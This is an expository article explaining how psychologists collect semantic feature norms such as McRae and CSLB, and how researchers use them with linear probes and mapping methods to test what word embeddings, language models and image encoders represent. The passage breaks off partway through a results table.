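# Semantic feature norms from psychology as concept vocabularies for probing neural networks

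## What are semantic feature norms, and how are they collected?

Semantic feature norms are datasets that record what people know about everyday things, in their own words. Psychologists build them by giving many people a word such as *turtle* and asking each person to write down its characteristics, such as "it has a shell", "it swims" or "it is a reptile". The thing the word names is called a concept, each statement is called a feature, and the dataset records how many people wrote each one. Some papers call the datasets "property norms" and the features "properties" or "attributes". Psychologists have collected norms since the 1970s to study how memory organises meaning. More recently, computer scientists have used them to evaluate artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognition.

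A neural network works on vectors, which are lists of unlabeled numbers. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common assumption that each vector is a sum of simpler vectors, one for each concept present. In a toy example, the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], so the vector for *dogs jump* is [2.6, 1.5]. Anyone who sees only the sum has to know what to look for before they can separate it into its parts. Inspecting one neuron at a time doesn't help much, because a single neuron can respond strongly to two quite different concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the insides of these systems, calls this polysemanticity.

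So a researcher needs a concept vocabulary, meaning a fixed set of human-readable concepts in whose terms to test or explain the network, and it has to come from outside the network. A researcher who makes one up at their desk will tend to look only for what they already expect. Psychologists had something better on the shelf: hundreds of ordinary objects, thousands of features that ordinary people had thought worth mentioning, and a record of which features go with which objects, which can serve as an answer key. (One trap for readers who move between the two fields: people who study the insides of networks often use "feature" for the pattern inside the network. In the norms a feature is only ever a statement that people wrote down.)

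Most of this testing involves word embeddings, language models or image encoders. A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word and is learned from the words that appear near it in text. GloVe, a widely used set, gives each word 300 numbers derived from counts of which words occur together, so *turtle* and *tortoise* get similar numbers if they appear near similar words. A language model also learns from text, typically by predicting the next word, but it computes a new vector each time a word appears, so its vector for *seal* will differ between a sentence about the Arctic and one about envelopes. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector. Some encoders learn from pictures alone, for instance by filling in hidden patches, while others, such as CLIP, learn by matching pictures to captions.

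Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) compared all of these against norms in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, and they explain why an older kind of check was not enough for them. That check measures how close two words' vectors are and compares the result with people's ratings of how similar the words are. A good match shows that *turtle* lies near *tortoise*, but not whether the shell, the slowness or the word "reptile" put them there. Features let a researcher test one attribute at a time. According to Oneata and colleagues, the computational linguists Marco Baroni and Alessandro Lenci first used a large set of norms in this way in 2008, on early models that learned word meaning from text. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), a paper on stereotypes in language models, uses human judgements from the same set to check a new way of scoring the models.

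### From Rosch and Mervis to the modern procedure

The lists began as evidence in an argument about categories. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, doubted that all members of a category such as furniture or fruit share defining features. They took six common categories with 20 members each and gave 400 psychology students six items apiece, so that 20 students described each item. The students had 90 seconds per item to write down its attributes. They were told not to free associate, for example by writing *father* for bicycles because bicycles reminded them of their father. Four of the categories had a single attribute true of all 20 members, and two had none. Overlapping attributes linked the members of each category, and the members that shared the most attributes with the rest were the ones people had rated as the best examples.

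Two judges then removed clearly false attributes from the lists. When an attribute listed for one item was obviously true of another, they added it to the second item too. The large English norms that came later were not corrected in a comparable way. They include only the features people wrote down, and the missing features matter a good deal when the lists are used as the correct answers.

Work on neural networks mostly uses two of those later datasets. The psychologist Ken McRae and three colleagues published the first, usually called the McRae norms, in 2005. The second, the CSLB norms, is named after the Cambridge laboratory that produced it, the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) describes how the dataset was made in enough detail to follow one word through the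 whole process.

The compilers first choose the concepts. The McRae and CSLB teams both looked for names of concrete objects, living and nonliving, and tried to avoid ambiguous words. The CSLB team kept the 490 of the 541 McRae concepts that suited British participants, dropping words such as *cougar*, *chickadee*, *caribou* and *tomahawk*. They then added others, partly because *dandelion* was the only flower in the McRae set, which made "is a flower" seem unique to dandelions. The additions included *buttercup*, *daisy*, *sunflower* and *pansy*.

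Researchers then ask people to list each concept's features. McRae's participants filled in paper booklets of 20 to 24 nouns, with ten blank lines under each. The instructions suggested kinds of answer (how the thing looks, sounds, smells, feels or tastes, what it is made of, what people use it for, where it comes from) and gave *duck* as an example, with sixteen features from "is a bird" to "is edible". CSLB participants worked online at home, in sessions of about an hour and 30 concepts, for £6 a session. For every feature, they picked a linking word from a menu (*is*, *has*, *does*, *made of*, or "…" for anything else) and typed the rest. The researchers asked for at least five features per concept. In both projects, about 30 people described each concept. One person's list is unreliable because people put their descriptions together on the spot and would write different ones another time.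 *A Set of Semantic Norms for German and Italian* (Kremer and Baroni, 2010) gives this variability as the reason for pooling answers.

Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, blame the menu for stilted entries such as "does make choice" for the concept *menu*. In their own norms, they showed people pictures instead of words and let them answer freely.

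### What happens to a turtle

The answers from thirty people are messy, and sorting them takes most of the work. The CSLB software removed words like *really* and *very*, separated words into stems and endings so that singular and plural forms would match, and split compound answers. Following McRae's practice, it also counted "has a long neck" as "has a neck", and split "is green or red" into "is green" and "is red". The table shows some of the output for *turtle* before manual editing.

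| Feature of *turtle* | Count |
|---|---|
| has a shell | 23 |
| does swim | 18 |
| does lay | 16 |
| is a reptile | 10 |
| is an animal | 10 |
| does lay eggs | 9 |
| is green | 8 |
| is slow | 7 |
| has a tail | 4 |
| has flippers | 4 |
| has a beak | 3 |
| is cold-blooded | 1 |

"Has a shell" is strongly supported, since 23 people wrote it. The third row, "does lay", is an error. Participants had written about laying eggs, in various wordings, and the splitting rule turned "does lay" into a separate feature. The editors had to delete it by hand. They also corrected spelling and repaired entries where someone had picked the wrong linking word, such as "does in the sea". The counts at this stage are counts of entries, so the 18 for "does swim" come from 17 people, one of whom mentioned swimming twice.

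Splitting answers by hand then raises some counts. Besides the nine participants counted for "does lay eggs", three others wrote that turtles lay eggs on the beach or on beaches. The editors' rule is to split such an answer into "lays eggs on the beach" and "lays eggs", which raises the count for "lays eggs" to at least 12.

After splitting, the editors merge synonyms. A person who has written one phrase will seldom write another that means the same thing, so the team checked whether similar phrases came from different people. "Made of cloth", "made of material" and "made of fabric" did, so the team treated them as a single feature. In an example from the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain's *Property Norms* page, "tastes good", "is tasty", "is delicious" and "is yummy" all become "is tasty" for *apple*. Finally, the editors make the wording uniform across concepts, so that animals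 that "live in packs" and animals that "live in groups" share a feature. To find candidates, the team searched by computer for pairs of features that belong to similar concepts but don't necessarily appear together, such as "is absorbent" and "does absorb".

The final step is a cutoff that removes features too few people listed. McRae's team kept a feature only if at least five of the 30 participants had listed it for that concept. The CSLB team published every feature listed by at least two people and let users set their own threshold. In the raw turtle counts, flippers and beak meet a cutoff of two but not five. Four people wrote "has a tail" and a fifth wrote "has a little tail", which the software had left whole, so the tail meets McRae's cutoff only if an editor splits that answer.

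Every published norm contains many such small decisions, and careful researchers make them differently. Antal and de Almeida object to the splitting rule itself because they consider "long neck" plus "neck" redundant, and they reduce both to "neck". Kremer and Baroni followed McRae's labels as closely as they could, but they merged "carnivore" with "eats meat" rather than treat the first as a category and the second as a behaviour.

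### The concept-feature matrix

The result is a table called the concept-feature matrix, with a row for each concept and a column for each feature. Each cell contains the production frequency, which is the number of participants who listed that feature for that concept. Many users simplify this number to yes or no.

Production frequency measures how readily people think of a feature and write it down, not how true or typical the feature is. *The Missing Minimal Pair* turns the counts into a preference between two opposed features, roughly the share of mentions that went to *cool* out of all mentions of *cool* or *warm*. Most of the human scores are close to 0 or 1, because a concept that is given one of the two words is rarely given the other. The human scores work well for separating cool things, such as cucumbers, from warm things, such as ovens, but they are little use for ranking cool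 things by coolness. Scores from language models are spread much more evenly.

A row of the matrix is itself a vector, and unlike the vectors in a network, each of its numbers has a name. Two rows can be compared with the cosine, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical profiles:

$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i A_i B_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the entries for feature $i$ in the two rows. Take *car* and *scooter*, for which *Statistical Analysis of Multisensory and Text-Derived Representations on Concept Learning* picks out some McRae features. Both have wheels and an engine, both are fast, both are vehicles, and people use both for transportation. The car alone has four wheels, doors and a steering wheel, while the scooter alone has two wheels, handlebars and riders in helmets. With yes/no cells and only these eleven features, the cosine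 is 5 / (√8 × √8), or 0.625.

The main statistic for each feature column is its distinctiveness, which is one divided by the number of concepts that have the feature. Researchers usually call a feature distinctive if it belongs to only one or two concepts in the dataset and shared if it belongs to three or more. A distinctive feature such as an udder helps to tell a cow from a horse, while a shared feature such as wings helps to identify something as a bird. Distinctiveness depends on which concepts the dataset includes. For example, "is a flower" has a distinctiveness of 1 when *dandelion* is the only flower, but one fifth once the four flowers added in CSLB also have the feature.

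### The McRae, CSLB and Buchanan norms

The McRae norms cover 541 concepts and roughly 2,500 different features, from about 725 participants. The CSLB norms cover 638 concepts and roughly 2,700 features, from 123 participants. Both had 30 people describe each concept, so the average McRae participant described around 22 concepts and the average CSLB participant more than 150. A few prolific volunteers could therefore influence the CSLB data more.

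Devereux and colleagues compared the two on their 415 shared concepts, using a cutoff of five for both and excluding features that name a category.

| Average per concept, 415 shared concepts | McRae | CSLB |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Shared features | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Distinctive features | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Mean distinctiveness | 0.35 | 0.26 |

The CSLB lists are longer than the McRae lists, and more of their features recur across concepts. In each of the ten largest categories, members also resemble one another more in the CSLB data. Devereux and colleagues suggest that this is because the CSLB compilers took more care to include a closely related concept for every concept and merged synonyms more systematically. Both explanations concern the compilers' choices, not differences in what British and North American participants know about the concepts.

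The McRae and CSLB norms overlap heavily but still differ in many cells, even though the two teams asked nearly the same question about the same words and processed the answers in nearly the same way. Of 446 shared features in the McRae norms and 598 in the CSLB norms, 341 are the same. The number of features per concept correlates at only 0.35 between the two datasets, while the pairwise similarities between concepts correlate at 0.62. The paper stresses that all the correlations are highly significant, but that is not a demanding standard with 415 concepts. If a network's output conflicts with one dataset on a particular cell, it may well match the other.

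The third collection, *English semantic feature production norms* (Buchanan, Valentine and Maxwell, 2019), is by far the largest of the three, with 4,436 concepts. The researchers gathered feature lists for 1,914 new words from 198 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, using a lightly adapted version of McRae's instructions. They combined these with 1,808 words from earlier work by Buchanan's group, with the McRae norms, and with 456 nouns and verbs from David Vinson and Gabriella Vigliocco. About 70% of the concepts are nouns, 15% are adjectives and 12% are verbs, and the rest include adverbs and conjunctions. Some workers pasted in text from Wikipedia, and the researchers estimate that these and other unusable entries made up about 2% of submissions.

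The larger difference is in what counts as a feature. Buchanan and colleagues split answers into single words and reduce them to their roots, so "four legs" yields two features, *four* and *leg*, and *leave*, *leaving* and *left* count as one. They keep a feature if at least 16% of participants gave it, which is equivalent to McRae's threshold of five in 30, or if it ranks among the top five for that word. This suits comparison with text-based models, which also count words, and avoids many judgement calls about phrasing. But single words lose the relation between a thing and its feature. For example, *table* and *trousers* would share the feature *leg*, though a table has legs and trousers are worn on them. The McRae and CSLB phrases are therefore better for testing whether a network represents a thing as having legs, and papers on probing mostly use those two sets.

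### Types of feature

Psychologists also sort features by the kind of knowledge they involve. George Cree and McRae developed the usual scheme for the McRae data. Dilkina and Lambon Ralph (2013), in *Conceptual Structure within and between Modalities*, summarise it as nine types. Seven are perceptual: colour, visible parts and surfaces, visible motion, sound, touch, taste and smell. The eighth, functional, covers how people use or interact with the thing, and the ninth, encyclopedic, covers the remaining features. Features that name a category, such as "is a bird", are classed separately as taxonomic.

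The McRae entry for *celery* has most of these. Celery is green (colour), has stalks and leaves (parts), goes into salads (functional), grows in gardens (encyclopedic) and is a vegetable (taxonomic). The entry also includes both "tastes good" and "tastes bland", because enough people listed each one to meet the cutoff and the features didn't have to be consistent.

Many psychologists do not regard taxonomic features as true semantic features and remove them before analysis, because they see a category as the combination of the other features. The CSLB files keep taxonomic features but tag them. People who test networks often leave them in, which makes any score averaged over all features depend partly on how many are category names.

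People do not always agree on a feature's type. Kremer and Baroni, who used a related scheme with types such as part, quality, behaviour and location, asked a second native speaker of each language to label 100 phrases. Agreement was 0.84 for German and 0.68 for Italian, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is respectable, but a claim such as "this network handles functional features worse than visual ones" still depends on which features are labelled functional, and annotators disagree about some features.

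### What psychologists do with the norms

Psychologists use the norms mainly to choose materials for experiments and to build models of memory. People recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one, an effect known as semantic priming, and researchers can measure in advance how related two words are by the overlap between their feature lists. People also process a word faster when its concept has more listed features. Some patients with brain damage lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep their knowledge of tools, or the reverse, and several theories explain this pattern by how features are shared within each domain. Researchers also use these feature statistics in brain-imaging studies to track how the brain gets from the sight of an object to its meaning.

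Following McRae's own discussion, Kremer and Baroni argue that people draw on their knowledge systematically when they write features down, so the features are evidence about that knowledge even if the brain doesn't store a list. This evidence is limited by language, because some knowledge is easier to put into words than other knowledge. For example, it is easy to write that people use doors, but hardly anyone describes where the handle sits or how big it is, though everyone who opens a door knows both.

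## How is a norm turned into a test of a network?

Most tests based on norms use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one feature from a network's vectors. The network is frozen, meaning that nothing inside it changes while the probe is trained. If a simple probe can predict from a word's vector whether the thing it names has a shell, even for words it wasn't trained on, the vector must carry some information that correlates with having a shell. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, applied this method to two widely used sets of word embeddings, GloVe and word2vec.

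### One probe for each feature

The researcher starts with one column of the concept-feature matrix, say "has a shell", and turns it into labels. Every concept for which enough people listed the feature gets a yes, and every other concept gets a no. The researcher then looks up the network's vector for each concept and fits a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

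Here $x$ is the concept's vector and $w$ is a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives a single number, $w \cdot x$. The function $\sigma$ maps that number to a value $p$ between 0 and 1, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the concept has the feature. A value above 0.5 counts as a yes.

For example, suppose the vectors had only two numbers, *turtle* were (2, 1), *chair* were (−1, 1) and training had settled on the weights (1.5, −0.5). Then *turtle* gets 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, which $\sigma$ turns into 0.92, and *chair* gets −2, which becomes 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until the yes concepts score near 1 and the no concepts near 0. The weights define a flat boundary through the space of vectors, with the shelled things on one side if training succeeds. Each feature has its own probe with its own weights.

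### Overfitting

A real GloVe vector has 300 numbers, so the probe has 300 weights to set and very few positive examples to learn them from. The average McRae feature belongs to fewer than three concepts. If five concepts have shells, some combination of 300 weights will almost certainly pick out those five, whether or not it has anything to do with shells. It might work only because all five words happen to appear in seafood recipes. A probe that overfits in this way does perfectly on the concepts it learned from and then fails on a new one, such as *tortoise*.

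*Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (Quigley, 2026) shows mathematically that if no concept's vector is a weighted sum of the others, a linear readout exists for every labelling of the concepts, including a random one. This requires vectors with at least as many numbers as there are concepts, but many language models have vectors that long. The McRae norms have 541 concepts, and the ten models tested in *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) have vectors of 1,024 to 5,376 numbers. GloVe and word2vec vectors have fewer than 541 numbers, but Quigley found that a flat boundary still perfectly separates the concepts labelled yes from those labelled no for most of the features tested. A perfect score on the training concepts is therefore almost worthless as evidence, and the useful measure is the probe's score on concepts it did not train on.

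The simplest way to test a probe on concepts it hasn't seen is leave-one-out testing. The researcher removes one concept, trains the probe on the rest, tests it on the missing one, and repeats this for every concept. Oneata and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which requires fewer training runs. They split the concepts into five groups with the same share of concepts labeled yes in each, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and rotated until every group had served as the test. They did this twice and averaged the ten scores.

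Researchers can also make overfitting less likely with regularisation, which penalises large weights. Training then minimises the probe's errors plus $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$, where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A moderate penalty pushes the probe towards broad patterns and away from odd combinations that happen to suit five words. If the penalty is too large, the weights shrink to almost nothing and the probe gives every concept the same answer.

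Lucy and Gauthier chose $\lambda$ separately for each feature, by leave-one-out testing. They picked the value that maximised

$$\frac{1}{n_{\text{yes}}}\sum_{j \in \text{yes}} \log p_{-j}(\text{yes}) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{no}}}\sum_{k \in \text{no}} \log p_{-k}(\text{no})$$

where $p_{-j}$ is the prediction of a probe trained without concept $j$. Because each half is an average, five yeses count for as much as several hundred nos. Without that balance, a penalty that made the probe answer "no" to everything would look excellent.

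The researchers used the left-out concepts to set the penalty, but the F1 scores they published appear to come from the final probes, which were fitted to all the concepts. If so, the scores measure how well a penalised probe separates concepts it was fitted to, and they are probably higher than scores on new concepts would be.

Oneata and colleagues did the opposite, testing on held-out concepts but using no penalty. When a flat boundary separates the training concepts perfectly, an unpenalised logistic regression can always improve its fit slightly by making its weights larger, so no set of weights is best and the result depends on when the software stops. The scores still measure performance on concepts the probe wasn't trained on, but a well-chosen penalty might have raised them, perhaps by more for some networks than for others.

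Both teams also dropped every feature that belonged to fewer than five concepts, since a probe can't learn much from two or three examples and five-fold testing needs at least one positive example in each fold. This left Lucy and Gauthier with 267 of the 2,526 McRae features and 775 of the 2,725 CSLB features. The method therefore leaves out about nine in ten McRae features, and these are the most distinctive ones because they belong to the fewest concepts. For example, if only the cow has an udder, a probe trained on the cow has no other positive example to be tested on.

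### Scoring the answers

Suppose a dataset has 500 concepts and 20 of them have the feature. A probe that answers "no" every time is right for 480 of the 500, which is 96% accuracy, without having found a single concept with the feature. Now take a probe that has learned something:

| | Feature listed | Feature not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe answers yes | 12 | 6 |
| Probe answers no | 8 | 474 |

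Its accuracy is 97.2%, barely better than that of the useless probe. Researchers therefore use two other measures. Precision is the share of the probe's yeses that are correct, here 12 of 18, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the true cases that it found, here 12 of 20, or 0.60. The F1 score combines them in a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.60}{0.67 + 0.60} \approx 0.63$$

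The probe that always answers "no" finds nothing, so its recall is 0 and its F1 score counts as 0.

With so few yeses, one more correct answer would raise the score from 0.63 to 0.67, so a gap of a few points between two networks on a single feature means little. Averages over a few hundred features are much more stable. Some of the six false alarms may also be correct, since a feature can be true of a concept even if too few people listed it for the norms to include it.

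A score of 0.63 also needs a baseline. If someone knew only that 4% of the concepts have the feature and said yes to a random 4% of them, about 4% of those yes answers would be correct and they would find about 4% of the true cases, for an F1 score of about 0.04. Oneata and colleagues subtract this expected score and call the result selectivity, which here is 0.63 − 0.04 = 0.59. The average baseline in their own data is higher, at 0.114, because they used an expanded version of the McRae norms in which many more concepts have each feature.

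The term comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where it has a slightly different meaning. They were concerned that a probe might simply memorise the answers. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's vectors. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it, which a probe could learn only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have got most of its score on the real tags by memorising. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the flexible one. This is a good reason to keep probes simple, and there is hardly any choice with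 norms, because they have too few yes answers to train anything more elaborate.

Oneata and colleagues subtract a guesser's score instead of training a probe on random labels because each concept normally appears only once in a norms dataset. In Hewitt and Liang's data, the same word appears many times, in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can score well by memorising its tag. But if *turtle* is in the test group of a norms dataset, nothing the probe memorised about other words will reveal a random label for *turtle*, so it can do little better than guess. The two baselines should therefore be about the same for held-out concepts.

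Papers still differ enough that their selectivity figures are not comparable. Tikhomirova and Wulff predicted numerical scores for words, including how common a word is, how fast people recognise it and how they rate it on qualities such as concreteness or pleasantness. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe explains, and for their baseline they shuffled the scores among the words. The baseline $R^2$ was always negative, as low as −0.58, because a probe trained on shuffled scores does worse than one that always predicts the average. Selectivity is the raw score minus the baseline, so in their study it is always higher than the raw score.

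Zero selectivity is also an easy baseline to beat. Oneata and colleagues ran their test on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of SigLIP, an image encoder similar to CLIP, and it scored 15.4 points after the subtraction. Pictures differ in colour and texture, and even a random network preserves some of that information, so a trained image encoder needs to beat 15.4 before any of its selectivity can be credited to training.

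### Predicting the whole list at once

The other main approach predicts a concept's entire row of the matrix in one step, without separate probes. In *From distributional semantics to feature norms*, Făgărășan, Vecchi and Clark (2015) wanted to extend the McRae norms to new words without paying people to describe them. They used 400 concepts to train a linear map from a word's vector to 2,526 numbers, one for each McRae feature. Each number estimates how many people would have listed that feature for the word. They tested the map on 138 held-out concepts.

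Partial least squares regression fits the map from word vectors to features. It finds a direction in the space of word vectors and a matching direction in the space of features, such that concepts far along one tend to be far along the other. One such pair might separate animals from tools. It then finds further pairs, here for a total of 50, and predicts every feature from a concept's position along those 50 directions. This helps with rare features. Three examples of "has a beak" are too few to learn from alone, but beaks go with wings and feathers, which have plenty of examples. However, some detail is lost because 50 directions cannot keep 2,526 features apart.

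The predictions for *seaweed* show both sides:

| Top predicted features of *seaweed* | In the McRae list? |
|---|---|
| is edible | yes |
| lives in water | no |
| is green | yes |
| swims | no |
| is small | no |

The predicted row for *seaweed* was closest to the rows for *shrimp*, *perch*, *trout* and *salmon*. The map apparently grouped seaweed with seafood, and so wrongly predicted that it swims. "Lives in water" is true of seaweed but also counts as an error, because too few McRae participants listed it. For *horse*, the top five predicted features were "an animal", "has 4 legs", "is large", "has legs" and "lives on farms", all of which are in the norms.

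Făgărășan and colleagues scored the map by checking whether a concept's real row was among the 20 rows most similar to the predicted one. With the word vectors behind these examples, the real row was in the top 20 for 49% of the test concepts, against 3.7% by chance, but it was the closest row for only 3%. The map therefore usually gets the general kind of thing right but seldom identifies the exact concept. For example, its predicted row for jar was most similar to the rows for bucket, strainer, pot and spatula. Făgărășan and colleagues suggest that the map had too few discriminating features to learn that a jar usually has a lid and a bucket doesn't.

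*Feature2Vec* (Derby, Miller and Devereux, 2019) keeps the GloVe word vectors fixed and learns a vector for every feature in the same space. Training moves the vector for "has a beak" towards the vectors of words people had listed it for and away from those of a random sample of other words. To predict the features of a new word, the method ranks all the features by how close their vectors are to the word's. This is much like the single-feature probe. Training raises or lowers $\sigma(v_f \cdot v_w)$, where $v_f$ is the feature's vector and $v_w$ the word's, and since the word's vector never changes, the feature's vector acts as the probe's weights $w$.

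To compare the methods, Derby and colleagues took a concept with, say, 12 listed features, looked at the top 12 predictions, and counted how many were on the list. The results for the McRae norms, in percent:

| Method | Training concepts | Held-out concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial least squares, 50 directions | 49.5 | 31.7 |
| Partial least squares, 120 directions | 68.7 | 33.0 |
| Feature2Vec | 90.7 | 35.3 |

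Feature2Vec scores highest, but by much less than the first column suggests. The bottom row is 41 points above the top row on the training concepts but fewer than 4 points above it on new ones, so most of the apparent gain is overfitting. The held-out scores are also somewhat too low, for the same reason as with seaweed. The top ten predictions for *kingfisher* included wings, a beak, feathers and laying eggs. The predictions for *dragon*, which is not in the norms, included being dangerous, having claws and being able to fly, but also being both big and small.

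Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, are much more sceptical of predicting whole lists. They mapped vectors from BERT, an early language model, onto the McRae norms and got an F1 score of 0.25 for the top ten predictions. When they reassigned the features to concepts at random, the score was still 0.10. They conclude that such scores come largely from the structure of the dataset and not from meaning. That seems too strong for this result, since 0.25 is two and a half times 0.10, but the random score does show that zero is the wrong baseline. This is probably because some features are very common, so a map that predicts "made of metal" for everything will often be right. They also mapped the norms onto themselves, as a ceiling, and reached only 0.27, so a low score in a test like this may be due more to the method than to the network.

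### Words in context

BERT gives *fire* one vector in a sentence about a campfire and another in a sentence about gunfire, but the norms have only one list of features per concept. To deal with this mismatch, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, collected up to 200 occurrences of each word from a large British text collection and ran them through BERT. BERT processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces its own vector for every word, and they used the vectors from layer 8. They either averaged a word's vectors or sorted them into five clusters of similar uses, then learned a map from these to the norms. The map can then be applied to a single occurrence, turning the vector of *fire* in one particular sentence into a list of features.

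They did this for the McRae norms, the Buchanan norms, and a dataset by the neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues in which people rated 535 words on 65 fixed qualities. Overall, partial least squares worked best for the McRae and Buchanan norms, which list features, and a small neural network worked best for Binder's ratings, which give every word a value for every quality. *SCRIBE* (2026) also extends Binder's qualities to words in context, using ratings from a language model.

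For gunfire, the most distinctive McRae features were "a weapon", "used for killing", "made of metal", "is loud" and "used for war". For a cooking fire, they included "found in kitchens", "requires gas" and "an appliance". These are features of guns and ovens, the closest concepts in the norms. For a destructive fire, which isn't close to any McRae concept, the list included "a mammal" and "made of cement". A map of this kind always returns a list, even when no sensible features are available. Făgărășan and colleagues tried theirs on *love* and got "an animal", "made of metal" and "is sharp". The Buchanan norms also cover abstract words and verbs, and Chronis and colleagues got more sensible lists from them.

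A better check uses the 20 McRae words that have two meanings and a separate feature list for each, such as "hose", which can mean a garden hose or stockings. Chronis and colleagues held these words out of training and predicted their features from real sentences. The predictions scored 0.50, where 1 would mean that the top predictions were exactly the features listed for the right meaning. They consider this strong because the best published score on the easier task without context was 0.36, though the two scores aren't directly comparable.

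The map was then used to study grammar. In "They consumed an ugly five meals", the word *meals* scored 0.18 on the Buchanan feature *measure*, against 0.05 in "They consumed five ugly meals". The higher score fits what linguists had already argued, that the first construction treats the noun as a single quantity.

### Where a concept's vector comes from

Everything described so far requires one vector per concept. A researcher can look that vector up in GloVe, but with a language model must decide what text to feed in, which part of the word to read from and which layer to use. These decisions can matter more than the choice of network, as Oneata and colleagues found with Gemma, a two-billion-parameter language model from Google. The table shows how Gemma's F1 selectivity, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose as they changed only how they extracted the vector.

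| Text given to Gemma | Part of the word | Layer | F1 selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | average of its pieces | input layer | 18.8 |
| The word with a space before it | average of its pieces | input layer | 32.8 |
| Ten sentences | average of its pieces | 1 | 36.5 |
| Ten sentences | average of its pieces | 18 (last) | 44.9 |
| Ten sentences | last piece | 18 (last) | 48.8 |
| Ten sentences | last piece | average of 9 to 18 | 49.8 |

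The largest single jump comes from putting a space before the word. Language models break rare words into pieces, and Gemma breaks *aardvark* into "aard" and "vark". In running text, the first piece includes the space before it, which makes it a different piece with a different vector, so a word without the space is unusual input.

Sentences help because later layers mix in information from the surrounding text, and averaging over ten sentences cancels out what is peculiar to each. Fifty sentences did no better than ten. Oneata and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, write the sentences. Because a sentence about a turtle may mention its shell, which could give away the feature being tested, they also tried a set in which GPT-4o was told to avoid the concept's known features. The score fell by only 0.6 points.

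The last piece works better than the average because Gemma processes text from left to right. When it computes the vector for "aard", it has not yet processed "vark", so only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole word. DeBERTa processes text in both directions and doesn't have this problem, so the vectors for all its pieces were averaged. DeBERTa also did best with different layers than Gemma, scoring 45.5 with the average of the input layer and the first six, compared with 31.4 for the last layer.

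Tikhomirova and Wulff compared such choices more systematically, although they predicted numerical scores instead of listed features. For ten models, they took vectors from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and from the average of 50 sentences found on the web. Context improved the prediction of all 58 measures. The 50 sentences did best, but the question came close with only one input per word. The last layer, which many researchers use by default, was never the best one for any measure in any model.

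Image encoders are given pictures instead of sentences. Oneata and colleagues used THINGS, which has photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. An encoder typically divides a picture into a grid and produces a vector for each square, so they averaged the vectors over the squares and then over all the pictures of the same object. *Language modulates vision* (2025), a study comparing image encoders with human brains, likewise averages 12 THINGS pictures per object. Averaging removes the lighting, the angle and the oddities of individual objects, but it keeps whatever the pictures have in common, including things that aren't part of the object. Two of the image encoders classed a tablecloth as having four legs, presumably because photographs of tablecloths usually show a table.

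All this makes networks hard to compare. With the bare word as input, Gemma scores 18.8, far below GloVe's 39.1 and not much above the untrained image encoder. With the best settings it scores 49.8, nearly level with SigLIP, the best image encoder, at 50.1. The first result alone would have suggested that a modern language model encodes less about everyday objects than GloVe, which is built from word counts. The 49.8 is also the best of eleven variants that Oneata and colleagues tried on Gemma, whereas they used the last layer of every image encoder without a similar search. SigLIP's lead of 0.3 points is therefore no evidence that images work better than text, and a search over its layers might have widened the gap.

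## Which features can be read from a network's representations?

Category names are the easiest features to read from almost every network that researchers have probed. A probe can usually detect whether a thing is a bird, but is much less reliable at detecting whether it is white. In early studies, researchers took this as a sign that networks trained on text learn little about how things look, sound and feel. Work on newer language models and image encoders has supported only part of that idea.

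### Word embeddings

According to *How Well Do Distributional Models Capture Different Types of Semantic Knowledge?* (Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues, 2015), Baroni and Lenci (2008) treated the ten words nearest to a concept's vector as its features, without using a probe, and found that category names were more prominent in text than other features. Rubinstein, Levi and colleagues then tested this difference with trained classifiers.

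Rubinstein and colleagues used the McRae features with at least 25 positive examples, which gave them seven taxonomic features and 13 others that they call attributive. For each feature, they trained a linear classifier, much like a logistic regression probe, on four sets of word embeddings and scored it on held-out concepts. The table gives some of the F1 scores. The word2vec variant in the last column learns from grammatical links between words, such as a verb and its object, rather than just from which words appear near each other.

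| Feature | word2vec | GloVe | Distributional Memory | Grammar-based word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a bird | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| clothing | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| a weapon | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| **Average of 7 taxonomic** | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| is dangerous | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
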